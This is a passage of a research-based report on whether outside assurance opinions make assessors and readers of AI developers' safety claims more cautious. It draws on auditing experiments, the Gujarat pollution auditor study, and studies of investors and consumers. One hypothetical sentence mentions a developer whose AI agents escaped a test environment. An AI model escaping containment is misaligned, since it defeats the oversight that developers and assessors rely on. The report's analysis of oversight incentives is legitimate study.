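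Gold and colleagues suggest that partners respond to obvious warning signs because they own part of the firm and would suffer most from a lawsuit. A reading more favourable to the strict rule is that it made senior auditors pay closer attention to signs they would otherwise have neglected, since they rated the more suspicious company higher under the strict rule but not under the lenient one. Both readings are uncertain, because the groups had only 12 to 19 people each and the evidence that the rule's effect depended on the warning signs was weak (*p* = 0.07).

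The second experiment also varied the deadline, giving auditors eight days or three months to report to a bank. Under the tight deadline, managers raised their fraud estimates while partners and senior managers lowered theirs, though both differences were only marginally significant. Gold and colleagues think that managers wanted a reason to call in an expert, which would help excuse a delay, whereas partners were responsible for keeping the audit on time and within budget. If so, the deadline affected the two groups differently because a high fraud estimate would help managers but create problems for partners.

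These experiments didn't test assurance opinions directly. The strict rule let auditors share responsibility with an expert, while an opinion makes the assessor responsible for a conclusion. Gold and colleagues also made consultation under the strict rule both mandatory and binding, so it isn't clear which feature mattered. The increases of 7 to 9 points therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of an assurance opinion. They do show that experienced outside auditors can reach different estimates from the same facts when the rules around their judgement change.

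### Accountability and the two routes to a higher rating

Psychologists define "accountability" as the expectation of having to justify one's judgements to others. Accountability theory holds that this expectation changes how people think as well as what they admit to thinking. In their review of earlier research, Gold and colleagues cite experiments in which auditors made better decisions when they expected to justify them, but also evidence that auditors may lean towards what their audience wants to hear. Whether accountability improves a judgement therefore depends partly on the audience, and this is a more serious problem when the audience is a client or superior.

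Accountability could lead assessors to rate risks higher by making them search harder. *Understanding Auditors’ Sense of Responsibility for Detecting Fraud Within Organizations* reports an experiment on 878 auditors (241 external and 637 internal). The researchers held some of them accountable for their work and left others anonymous. Accountable auditors felt more responsible for detecting fraud. They also thought of more procedures for finding it, and their greater sense of responsibility explained part of this difference.

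The experiment measured effort, so it isn't evidence that accountability raises risk ratings. An auditor who considers more ways to look for fraud has a better chance of finding it, though a longer list of procedures isn't necessarily a better one. A search may also find no fraud, in which case the auditor should become less worried.

The researchers used the triangle model of responsibility, which predicts that people feel more responsible when they know clearly what their task is, have a professional obligation to do it, and have personal control over how it goes. Obligation and control were related to the auditors' sense of responsibility, but clarity of the task was not. The finding about clarity is mildly encouraging for AI, where assessors often have to work with unclear criteria. The finding about control is less encouraging, because assessors can face restrictions. METR and Redwood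 Research, for example, couldn't query the model involved in the incident they investigated at OpenAI. Assessors restricted in this way may feel less responsible for the result, so asking them for an opinion might increase their effort less than accountability increased the auditors' effort.

External auditors felt most responsible for detecting fraud in financial statements, their traditional subject, while internal auditors felt about equally responsible for every type of fraud. An outsider who signs an opinion on one safety claim may likewise search hard for problems with that claim and pay less attention to other dangers, although nobody has tested this on AI assessors.

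Assessors may also rate a risk higher to protect themselves. If an auditor rates fraud risk low and a fraud later comes to light, colleagues or regulators may ask how the auditor missed it, whereas a rating that proves too high often goes unnoticed. Gold and colleagues make a related point about quality reviews, in which others inspect a finished audit. A reviewer will find it hard to object to a consultation if the auditor recorded a high fraud risk, but might question one if the recorded risk was low.

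Assessors can protect themselves without meaning to. Gold and colleagues distinguish deliberately reporting a higher risk from motivated reasoning, in which people unknowingly read evidence in a way that supports what they already want to do. An assessor who knowingly adds a margin could also give a best estimate if asked, but one who has come to see the evidence as worse than it is has no other estimate to give.

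If having to give an opinion makes assessors search harder, they should rate risks higher where something is wrong and lower where everything is in order, whereas self-protection should raise their ratings in both cases. The higher average ratings Boyle found are compatible with either explanation. However, a fixed experimental case limits searching, because participants can read the material more carefully but can't interview staff or order new tests. Experiments of this kind may therefore show the effects of self-protection more readily than the benefits of extra work.

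### When caution corrects a bias and when it creates one

The same added caution can make one assessor more accurate and another less accurate, as an invented example shows. Suppose an assessor examines a developer's claim that its safeguards block at least 98% of dangerous requests. The assessor must report a single figure for the failure rate, the share of dangerous requests that get through, but is uncertain about its true value, *X*.

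Each percentage point by which the report understates the failure rate costs the assessor *u*, perhaps in blame after an incident. Each point by which it overstates the rate costs *o*, perhaps in complaints from the developer. If the assessor reports *r*, the expected cost is

*u* × E[max(*X* − *r*, 0)] + *o* × E[max(*r* − *X*, 0)],

where E stands for the average over everything the assessor thinks possible.

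Raising *r* slightly reduces the assessor's loss by *u* per unit if the true rate is above *r*, and increases it by *o* per unit if the true rate is below. The assessor should keep raising *r* until the two expected effects balance, which happens when *u* × P(*X* > *r*) = *o* × P(*X* < *r*). Rearranging gives P(*X* < *r*) = *u*/(*u* + *o*). The best report is therefore the *u*/(*u* + *o*) quantile of the assessor's belief, which is the value with that probability, in the assessor's view, of being above the true rate.

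Suppose the assessor's belief about the failure rate is log-normal with a median of 2%, so that the natural logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The assessor then thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the true rate lies between 0.7% and 5.4%.

- With equal costs, the assessor reports the median, 2%.
- If understating costs four times as much as overstating (*u* = 4*o*), the assessor reports the 80th percentile, about 4.6%.
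- If overstating costs four times as much (*o* = 4*u*), the assessor reports the 20th percentile, about 0.9%.

In both cases this assessor thinks the developer's claim is as likely to be true as false, but reporting 4.6% makes the claim look badly wrong, while reporting 0.9% makes it look comfortably right.

Suppose a safety team has been writing descriptive reports, and its colleagues resent a false alarm far more than they notice a missed problem. If the team gives overstating the risk four times the weight of understating it (*o* = 4*u*), it reports 0.9%. Having to sign an opinion makes the team more afraid of missing something. If the two weights become equal, the team reports 2%, and the added caution has corrected a bias. A team that already weighted the two errors equally would report 2% without the requirement. If the requirement leads that team to give understating four times the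 weight of overstating, its report rises to 4.6%, which is biased upward.

Both teams raised their ratings by the same factor, about 2.3, so an experimenter who saw only the ratings couldn't tell the correction from the new bias.

This uncertainty applies to the audit experiments too. Gold and colleagues call the effect of the strict rule unjustified because the facts about the stock were equally ambiguous under both rules. But when two similar groups give different average estimates from the same facts, the difference shows only that at least one group is wrong. The lenient rule may have led auditors to rate the risk too low. Internal auditors can have reasons to rate risks low, as Norman and colleagues found when auditors lowered their ratings because they felt threatened. If Boyle's auditors also rated risks too low at first, the assurance report may have brought them closer to the truth,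 but the results don't show whether they started too low.

Even when overstating and understating the risk are equally bad for the assessor, the figure they report isn't the best one for every purpose. Someone who wants to predict how many dangerous requests will get through would need the average of the assessor's belief, which is about 3.3%. This is higher than the median because the true rate could be far above 2% but cannot be far below it. The assessor would report the average if understating were about 2.2 times as bad for them as overstating, so a moderate lean towards caution would serve that reader better than perfect balance.

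The size of the distortion also depends on how uncertain the assessor is. The next table keeps the median at 2% and varies only the standard deviation of the bell curve.

| | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstating costs four times as much | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Equal costs | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Understating costs four times as much | 3.0% | 4.6% | 7.1% |

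An assessor of AI safety claims will often be more uncertain than an auditor with established methods and years of comparable cases. The same fear of blame could therefore raise the AI assessor's estimate further, and the same fear of annoying the developer could lower it further. More testing would reduce both effects. If it cut the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 without moving the median, an assessor who fears blame would report a failure rate of 3.0% instead of 4.6%.

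## Does the caution survive when the company chooses and pays the assessor?

Assessors may lose their caution if the company they examine chooses and pays them. The best evidence is a field experiment on pollution auditors in India. Auditors hired by the plants they examined often reported illegal pollution as legal, and they became much more accurate when someone else chose, paid and checked them. The other experiments below come from financial auditing, and no comparable experiment covers assessors of AI developers.

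### How a high risk rating comes to have a price

Suppose a developer asks three assessors to bid to examine its claim that its safeguards block at least 98% of dangerous requests. It can look at their past reports and pick the most lenient. It pays the fee, and a year later it decides whether to rehire that assessor. Even if nobody asks for a favourable opinion, the assessor can see that an adverse one puts next year's fee at risk. The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't remove this pressure, because the assessor could still lose the next contract.

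The developer's choice of assessor can bias the results even when every assessor is honest. Assessors will disagree about borderline evidence, and developers that shop around will tend to hire those who sincerely see little risk.

The earlier calculation, in which an assessor reports a failure rate *r* and the true rate is *X*, needs only one more term to include lost business. Besides *u* for each percentage point of understatement and *o* for each point of overstatement, suppose each reported point now costs the assessor *c* in future fees, whether or not the figure is right. The best report then satisfies *u* × P(*X* > *r*) = *o* × P(*X* < *r*) + *c*, which rearranges to

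P(*X* < *r*) = (*u* − *c*)/(*u* + *o*).

An assessor might fear understating the rate four times as much as overstating it (*u* = 4, *o* = 1) and hold the same belief as before, with a median of 2% and a standard deviation of 1.

| Lost business per reported point (*c*) | Failure rate the assessor reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% |
| 1.5 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 or more | As close to zero as possible |

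More testing helps only while *c* is smaller than *u*, when an assessor who knew the true rate exactly would report it. Once *c* exceeds *u*, the assessor reports the lowest possible figure whatever the tests show, so it has no reason to spend money on them.

A client often cares mainly about meeting a threshold. A developer that has promised a failure rate of 2% or less gains little if the assessor reports 0.1% instead of 1.9%. An assessor who wanted to please the developer without attracting attention would report a figure just under 2%.

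### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did much the same with pollution limits. Since 1996 the state has required many highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state pollution board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board on 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a reformed system with four changes:

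- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

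The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The backchecks showed that the ordinary audits were misleading. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the backchecks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

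The reforms cut these false readings by about 80% and reduced the average amount by which auditors understated pollution by nearly 70%. Better firms joining the reformed system can't explain the change, because firms that worked under both systems were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when working under the reformed one.

The backchecks provide an independent measure of the truth, which Boyle's experiment lacked. Under the reforms, auditors reported more pollution and their reports were more accurate, though on average they still reported slightly too little. This shows that who hires and checks an assessor can matter a great deal. It doesn't show that an assurance opinion makes assessors more accurate, because auditors in both groups produced the same kind of report.

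Auditors in Gujarat mostly reported measurements, which another team could repeat. An assessor who judges whether a safety case is sound has more room to be lenient, and that leniency would be harder to prove.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the reformed system, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants outside the reformed group account for part of this difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

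The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. These plants also had the most to fear from the regulator. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%. Better information probably changed what plants did because the regulator was willing to act on it. A more accurate opinion on an AI developer might change little if no regulator, customer or board responded to it.

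### Which of the changes made the difference?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of each one. It also can't measure the effect of rules that already applied to every plant.

| Safeguard | Plants covered | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Reformed system | Worked as part of the package; no separate estimate |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Reformed system | Worked as part of the package; no separate estimate |
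| Backchecks | Reformed system; a sample of the others near the end | Worked as part of the package; tentative signs of a separate effect |
| Pay for accuracy | Reformed system, second year only | Suggestive evidence of a separate effect from before-and-after figures |
| Rotation after three years | Both groups | Not tested; false reports were common despite it |
| Licensing, with removal for false reports | Both groups | Not tested; false reports were common despite it |

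The evidence on paying auditors for accuracy depends on timing. Reported pollution under the reformed system had been falling as plants cleaned up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. This suggests auditors had still been understating pollution in the first year, although something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence on backchecks comes from surprise visits the researchers made to some ordinary plants late in the experiment. Auditors who had recently had a client checked became more accurate at those plants, perhaps because they realised they might be checked again.

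Duflo and colleagues argue that some of the changes would do little on their own. If a pool pays the auditors but plants still choose them, plants can keep choosing lenient ones. If an outsider assigns auditors but the fee doesn't cover the work, auditors will skip some of it. And if backchecks are the only change, auditors known for leniency will still win contracts. In the calculation above, assignment and pooled payment reduce *c*, the business an assessor loses by reporting a high figure, while backchecks raise *u*, what the assessor loses by understating it.

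Rotation has the weakest support of these safeguards. The three-year limit may have prevented even worse reporting, but it plainly wasn't enough. Duflo and colleagues add that longer assignments may be better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. This would apply to evaluators embedded at an AI developer, who might spend much of a short appointment learning how the company works.

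### Pressure that has nothing to do with fees

Having the assessor report to someone other than management doesn't help much if that person also dislikes bad news. Norman and colleagues found that internal auditors gave lower fraud ratings when they reported to the audit committee, and concluded that the committee itself could threaten an auditor's independence. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditors were paid from a pool that lost nothing when they reported a high reading. The prospect of a career in management may matter less, since it made little difference to the ratings in Chacko's study.

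A difficult client can also make a cautious assessor less thorough. The University of Florida's *Uncooperative clients can undermine audit quality, according to new study* describes four studies by Michael Ricci and Dan Rimkus, published in 2025. Auditors, especially younger ones, judged that clients who answered slowly, sent disorganised evidence or behaved aggressively were riskier, but then scrutinised them less.

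In another of these experiments, experienced client managers who were deliberately misreporting were more likely to be uncooperative, because they expected this to discourage the auditor from investigating. Shielding auditors from direct contact with the client largely solved the problem. Shielded auditors still rated uncooperative clients as riskier, but they no longer held back from investigating. The university's account doesn't say how large these effects were. For AI, the finding suggests that someone other than the evaluators should chase a developer for missing logs or delayed access.

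An assessor may also become more lenient after giving a critical opinion. Bauer, Bucaro and Estep (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of Material Weakness Reporting on Auditors’ Acceptance*, gave 89 auditors from two large firms a case about a furniture manufacturer. Some learned that their team would report a material weakness in the company's financial controls, and others learned that it had found none. All then decided how much of its $100.8 million of old stock the company should write off. The audit team's figures supported a write-off of up to $75.6 million, but the company's finance chief wanted only $39.8 million.

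The smallest write-off auditors would accept averaged $68.8 million when they had no weakness to report and $59.5 million when they reported one (*p* = 0.02, one-tailed). The difference is more than four times the $2 million that counted as material in this audit. Weak controls make errors in the accounts more likely, so they should have made the auditors stricter.

Bauer and colleagues attribute this to psychological licensing, in which people who have done one dutiful thing feel freer to relax about the next. The auditors' answers to follow-up questions fitted this explanation for two of the three kinds of weakness in the experiment. The auditors' pay didn't depend on their answers, so the effect doesn't require a financial motive. In a second experiment, with more senior auditors, a prompt about audit quality made those reporting a weakness stricter but may have made the others more lenient.

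An assurance opinion could therefore make an assessor more cautious about the claim it covers and less cautious about the next one. For example, an embedded evaluator who has just criticised how a developer monitors its agents might accept a generous reading of the developer's test results. Nobody has tested this on AI evaluators, but it could affect them because they will often make many judgements about the same company.

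### The market for quick SOC reports

The dispute over SOC 2 reports on data security is about a market for accountants' opinions that is now under price pressure. Dozens of software vendors sell tools for preparing these reports, and some promise results within hours. Most of the newer vendors aren't accounting firms, so they can't sign an opinion. Some refer clients to networks of accountants, often small firms, and their marketing sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year.

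In the February 2026 article in the Journal of Accountancy, established practitioners complain of reports that look identical apart from the client's logo. They also fear hurried examiners take the client's word on matters they should test. Many clients want a report only because a contract with a business partner requires one, so a cheap one serves them well unless the partner rejects it. Thorough firms therefore find it hard to charge for the extra work. Sean Linton, an audit partner who chairs a professional working group on SOC 2, says mid-sized firms face "intense fee pressures".

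The vendors reply that their tools make the reports more accessible and efficient. Even their critics agree that software can save time by collecting evidence directly from a client's systems. The critics also have an interest in the dispute, since they sell the slower, more expensive examinations, and the magazine belongs to their professional body. They give no figures on how often the quick reports are wrong. A trial like the one in Gujarat could provide those figures by having a different firm re-examine a random sample of clients, some with quick reports and some with slow ones.

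Until then, the price is a useful clue to how thorough an audit was. In Gujarat, the going rate for an audit was too low to pay for the readings. If an assessor offered the most basic level of AI audit for a tenth of the cost that Brundage and colleagues estimated, readers would have good reason to ask what the audit had left out.

### Who should hire the assessors of AI developers?

Several American proposals would have governments license private verifiers and let AI developers choose among them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that this would make verifiers lenient. He compares the arrangement to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling securities shopped around for favourable ratings. A government could withdraw the licences of lax verifiers,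 but Weil thinks it would need enough expertise to second-guess their technical judgements, and the case for private verifiers assumes that governments lack this expertise.

The Gujarat experiment supports his worry about leniency. Auditors there needed a licence, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for filing false reports. Licensing alone therefore doesn't solve the problem. But the board seldom did more than a formal review of the reports, so the experiment doesn't show that active supervision would fail.

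The experiment counts somewhat against Weil's second point. The pollution board didn't need to know more than the auditors, because it could have engineering colleges repeat some of the auditors' readings. The colleges held a different class of licence and didn't compete for the same plants. A government could similarly pay one AI assessor to repeat a sample of another's tests. This would work well for a count of blocked requests, but it would be harder for an opinion on a whole safety case, where two competent assessors may disagree.

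A government could also copy the rest of the package by drawing each developer's assessor at random from a list of licensed organisations and paying them from a levy on the industry. Random assignment is less useful if only a few organisations can do the work, and developers would have to entrust their secrets to an assessor they hadn't chosen. But random assignment deals directly with the conflict of interest, unlike many other proposed safeguards. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, recommends public registers of assessors, checks on their competence, peer review and disciplinary procedures. Most of these resemble the licensing rules that already existed in Gujarat, though peer review would be closer to a backcheck if the reviewers repeated some of the tests.

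### Can competition and reputation keep assessors honest?

Supporters of private verification expect competition to discourage lenient assessments. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, a non-profit that has drafted model legislation, describes a competitive market of licensed experts whose approval would give developers a "trusted signal". On this view, a verifier that passes everyone will soon lose its customers, because nobody will believe its reports. *Intermediaries Revisited* (2011), a draft paper on certification, notes that legal scholars often make this argument without looking closely at how real certification markets work.

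The closest test again comes from Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, compared 17 auditors that the plants had chosen. Some reported accurately, while the worst understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations. The head of the pollution board claimed to know which auditors were good and which were bad.

An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few auditors this could easily be chance. Plants that hired the more accurate auditor also faced about a fifth fewer costly penalties, and the evidence for this was stronger. The researchers think relatively clean plants hired accurate auditors to signal to the regulator that they would comply, while dirtier plants used lenient ones.

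Reputation can therefore keep some honest assessors in business, but it didn't make the whole market reliable. The same could happen with AI if careful developers hired strict assessors to demonstrate their care and reckless developers hired lenient ones. Readers would learn something from each developer's choice if they knew which assessors were strict, but the strictest assessors would be working for the companies that needed them least.

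Miles Brundage told Fortune (2026) that large companies buying AI models might demand audits to check that the models work as promised. Such buyers might insist on a strict assessor if a faulty model would hurt them. Weil doubts that pressure from customers is enough, because much of the danger from advanced AI falls on people other than the developer and its customers, as with July's attack on Hugging Face. A customer worried only about its own data may be satisfied with a report that leaves out risks to others.

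### Would insurers do better?

Weil would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the risk would have to pay the resulting claims, so it would have a reason to commission honest assessments. The developer could still choose its insurer, and an insurer that charged too much would lose the business. Weil thinks this competition would push prices towards the true risk. He points out that fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing company, when electricity was new and dangerous. This historical precedent is not experimental evidence, and Weil accepts that bearing the risk doesn't guarantee good verification.

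Insurance would work less well for extreme catastrophes, which are very unlikely in any one year and could cause losses larger than an insurer could pay. Weil concedes that the insurer would therefore have little more at stake than a paid auditor. He proposes making insurers disclose their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones and keeping public oversight of the most extreme risks. He also expects insurers to demand precautions that reduce both ordinary and catastrophic harm, such as better containment of models during tests. But a claim that a model can't help anyone build a weapon of mass destruction concerns the losses that insurers have least reason to price accurately, so even with insurance, such claims would need independently assigned assessors and repeated checks.

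## Do readers of an assured report see more risk or less?

Readers such as investors and consumers generally see less risk once an outside assessor has given a favourable opinion. The assessor may see more, as the internal auditors in Boyle's study rated fraud risk higher when they had to give an opinion.

The experiments on investors concern cybersecurity and sustainability reports, so they apply to AI developers only by analogy. The experiments on consumers concern AI, but they involve everyday products such as route planners and hiring tools, not developers' safety claims about advanced models. Most experiments of both kinds measured trust, or willingness to invest in a company or use a product, rather than how much risk people saw.

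### Investors and cyber risk

In *Assure or Insure Cyber Risk?*, Gauch and Quick (2025) did ask about risk. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom who had invested in shares and showed each one an extract from the annual report of an invented German online retailer. The extracts varied in whether an audit firm had given assurance on the company's cybersecurity and whether the company had bought insurance against cyberattacks, and each participant saw one of the four combinations.

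On a seven-point scale, willingness to invest averaged 5.43 with assurance and 4.59 without it. Gauch and Quick class this as a medium-sized effect (partial η² = 0.11, meaning that assurance explained about 11% of the variation that insurance did not). The ratings of cyber risk, also out of seven, differed much more:

| | No insurance | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Assurance | 4.2 | 2.6 |

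These risk ratings may exaggerate the effect of assurance. Each version of the extract included a chart on which the company rated the likelihood and impact of its cyber risk. Gauch and Quick left the chart out of a follow-up experiment, explaining that the risk there was constant, which suggests that the chart had differed between versions in the first experiment. Some participants may simply have repeated the company's own rating.

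Many participants also misread the extract. Of the 192 who spent long enough on it, 72 gave the wrong answer when asked whether the company had obtained cybersecurity assurance, and another 20 were wrong about the insurance. Some may have confused the assurance with the audit of the company's accounts, which the extract also mentioned. Gauch and Quick based their main results on the remaining 100, though they report that including everyone made no difference. When they repeated the experiment with business students, they found no significant effects.

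### When the company has already had an attack

Assurance seems to help a company more when readers already have a reason to doubt it. Frank, Grenier and colleagues (2023) summarise, in *Implications of Enhanced Cybersecurity Risk Management Reporting and Independent Assurance*, an experiment that three of them published in 2019. Investors recruited online read about a company that had or had not disclosed a past cyberattack. They saw management's assessment of the company's security, an independent assurance report, both, or neither.

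If the company hadn't disclosed an attack, management's own account was enough to make it a more attractive investment. Assurance was more valuable to a company that had disclosed an attack, because investors were more likely to question what management told them. Gauch and Quick describe a 2023 experiment by Perols that had a similar result. Students were more willing to invest when the assurance was more comprehensive, but only if the company had suffered an incident.

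By analogy, a developer with a clean record might gain little from adding an assurance opinion to its system card, while one whose agents had recently escaped a test environment might gain much more. It makes sense for readers to value an opinion more after past trouble if that trouble is a sign that management's reports are unreliable. But it also means that readers may demand an opinion only after something has gone wrong.

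*Three Studies on Cybersecurity Disclosure and Assurance* (Navarro Velez, 2019) tested whether investors reacted differently to a breach if the company had obtained assurance beforehand. Investors considered the management of assured companies more credible and valued those companies more highly, even though a breach could conceivably have made them feel misled by the assurance. The benefit was greatest in industries where investors didn't expect companies to obtain assurance.

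This result doesn't rule out a larger loss of trust in the assured companies. Suppose investors rate their trust in an assured company at 80 before a breach and 60 after it, and in an unassured one at 60 before and 50 after. The assured company is still rated higher, but its rating has fallen twice as far. Researchers would have to measure trust before and after a failure to find out whether it falls further when the system was assured. They would also need to ask about trust in the assessor, which may fall more than trust in the company.

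### How far readers adjust for a weaker opinion

Readers notice the difference between limited and reasonable assurance, but they may give it too little weight. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) compared 117 MBA students acting as investors with 110 auditors averaging nearly nine years' experience. Everyone read a fictional electronics company's report that it had beaten its water-saving target, then an auditor's report giving either limited or reasonable assurance. They then rated how confident they were that the company's information was fairly stated, accurate and complete. The table shows average confidence on a scale from 1 to 11.

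| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 6.49 | 7.38 | 0.89 |
| Auditors | 5.80 | 7.52 | 1.72 |

Investors and auditors were about equally confident under reasonable assurance, but investors were significantly more confident than auditors under limited assurance (*p* = 0.04). Moving from limited to reasonable assurance raised investors' confidence about half as much as auditors'. The evidence for this difference is modest (one-tailed *p* = 0.042).

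Investors trusted the weaker kind of report more than auditors did, even though participants had to answer questions about the type of assurance correctly before they could continue. Inattention therefore can't explain the gap. People who skim a real report might adjust their trust even less to the type of assurance.

Bhaskar and colleagues use the auditors' answers to describe what the profession thinks its work is worth, but auditors could be too pessimistic about limited assurance. The experiment also had no version without assurance, so it can't show how much confidence a limited opinion adds.

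The auditors also rated the risk that the engagement posed to the audit firm, such as lawsuits or damage to its reputation. They rated this risk higher for reasonable assurance, the stronger opinion, than for limited assurance, with averages of about 6.6 and 5.4. Like the readers, though, they had more confidence in the water figures when the assurance was reasonable.

Other results on the strength of assurance are mixed. *Investors' Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026) reports an experiment in which business students in Egypt reacted more favourably, on every key measure, to reasonable assurance. In an earlier experiment by Gauch and Quick, German bankers were more willing to lend to a company with assurance on its risk management, but the strength of the assurance made no apparent difference.

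This matters for AI because outsiders who spend a few weeks on a developer's systems can at best offer something like limited assurance. If readers respond like the investors in these experiments, some will give such an opinion more weight than its writers would.

### Labels on AI products

Few consumers will read an assurance report on an AI system, so some organisations offer certification labels, which show that a product has met set criteria. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested one such label on 302 Swiss residents, a sample representative of the population in age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated both systems out of 100, learned about the label, and then rated the systems again, assuming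 that both systems had earned it.

| | Before the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

All four increases were statistically significant, with small to medium effects. But everyone saw the label before giving their second rating, so some of the increase may have come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The foundation that created the label also paid for part of the survey, although it had no role in the design or analysis.

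The label's content is more troubling. An auditor checks 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. "Reliability" here includes keeping the service running, but the label gives no measure of how often the AI is right. About half of the participants chose medical diagnosis as their high-stakes case, where accuracy surely matters more than almost anything else. The label isn't an opinion on accuracy, though it could be weak evidence of it, since a company that protects its data carefully may also test its diagnoses carefully.

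In separate interviews with 12 people, some warned that a label without accuracy figures could encourage "blind trust". Only two of the 12 had understood "fair user interaction" in its intended sense. In the survey, 55% said the label addressed their concerns about AI.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments that labels made people trust AI systems more and intend to use them more. The first experiment had 128 participants, recruited through social media and mostly living in Germany. A label that listed principles of trustworthy AI had a stronger effect than a plain one. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled systems less, so a label can make the labelled product look safer and unlabelled ones look riskier.

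### Does it matter who signs?

Readers seem to care whether the assessor comes from outside the company, but less about which kind of outsider it is. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) reports conjoint experiments with 203 people in Germany. Participants judged options that differed in several features at once, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. The choice of certifying organisation most influenced how trustworthy an AI application seemed. The criteria and frequency of certification had a moderate influence, and self-certification had a negligible one.

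In the Swiss survey, 49% wanted a government body to award the label, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. Investors, however, showed almost no preference between types of outside assessor. In their follow-up experiment, Gauch and Quick told investors that the assurance came from either an audit firm or a technical inspection body. Among the 68 people who passed the comprehension checks, willingness to invest averaged 5.18 and 5.16 respectively. The Egyptian experiment also found no significant difference between audit firms and other assessors.

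These preferences are reasonable, but they don't protect readers from every kind of bias. The auditors in Gujarat were also outsiders, but their reports were badly wrong while the plants chose and paid them. A reader who checked only that the auditors were formally independent would have trusted those reports.

### Verification and reliance on AI advice

People also follow an AI system's advice more closely when they believe someone has checked it. Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, asked 181 people to play a team leader who was filling a vacancy. Participants rated how well each of three applicants suited the job, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system, and gave a final rating. The researchers then calculated the weight of advice:

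(final rating − first rating) / (recommended rating − first rating).

Someone who moves from 60 to 65 after seeing a recommendation of 80 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely.

| What participants believed | Average weight of advice | *p*-value against the first group |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system made the recommendation | 0.06 | |
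| An experienced colleague had verified the recommendation | 0.33 | 0.011 |
| They could set the system's priorities themselves | 0.30 | 0.023 |
| A colleague had used the system to make the recommendation | 0.25 | 0.068 |

Zysk and colleagues made several comparisons, so they required a *p*-value below 0.0125. Only verification met this threshold, and only narrowly. The three treatments may well have similar effects, since their averages are close and the groups had only 44 to 47 people each. The statistics also contain a small discrepancy, because the overall test as reported would fit 187 participants, not 181.

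The experiment is only loosely about assurance because the verifier was a colleague rather than an independent assessor. Its advantage over the label studies, which measured stated trust, is that it measured how people used the advice. But the recommendations were scripted, and the experiment didn't measure whether following them improved hiring decisions.

### Why the studies mostly test good news

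In the main experiments above, readers saw either a favourable opinion or label, or none at all. Limited assurance opinions were also favourable, because the assessor reported finding nothing wrong. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how readers would respond to a qualified or adverse opinion.

One reason is that companies seldom have to publish bad results from an examination they commissioned voluntarily. Under the Swiss scheme, a company that fails some of the criteria has to fix the problems before it receives the label. As Scharowski and colleagues point out, consumers can't tell whether an unlabelled product failed the audit or never had one.

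Researchers also often want to know whether assurance benefits the company that pays for it, which leads them to compare a favourable opinion with no opinion. An adverse opinion is harder to study because readers learn about a fault as well as the assurer's conclusion. To separate their effects, an experiment would need another group that read about the same fault in a descriptive report.

AI may soon provide real examples, because the Illinois law will make large developers publish even their unfavourable audits.

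### How much less should a reader worry?

If assessors approve true claims more often than false ones, a favourable opinion is evidence that the claim is true, so it is reasonable for readers to see less risk. How much less depends on how often the assessor approves false claims.

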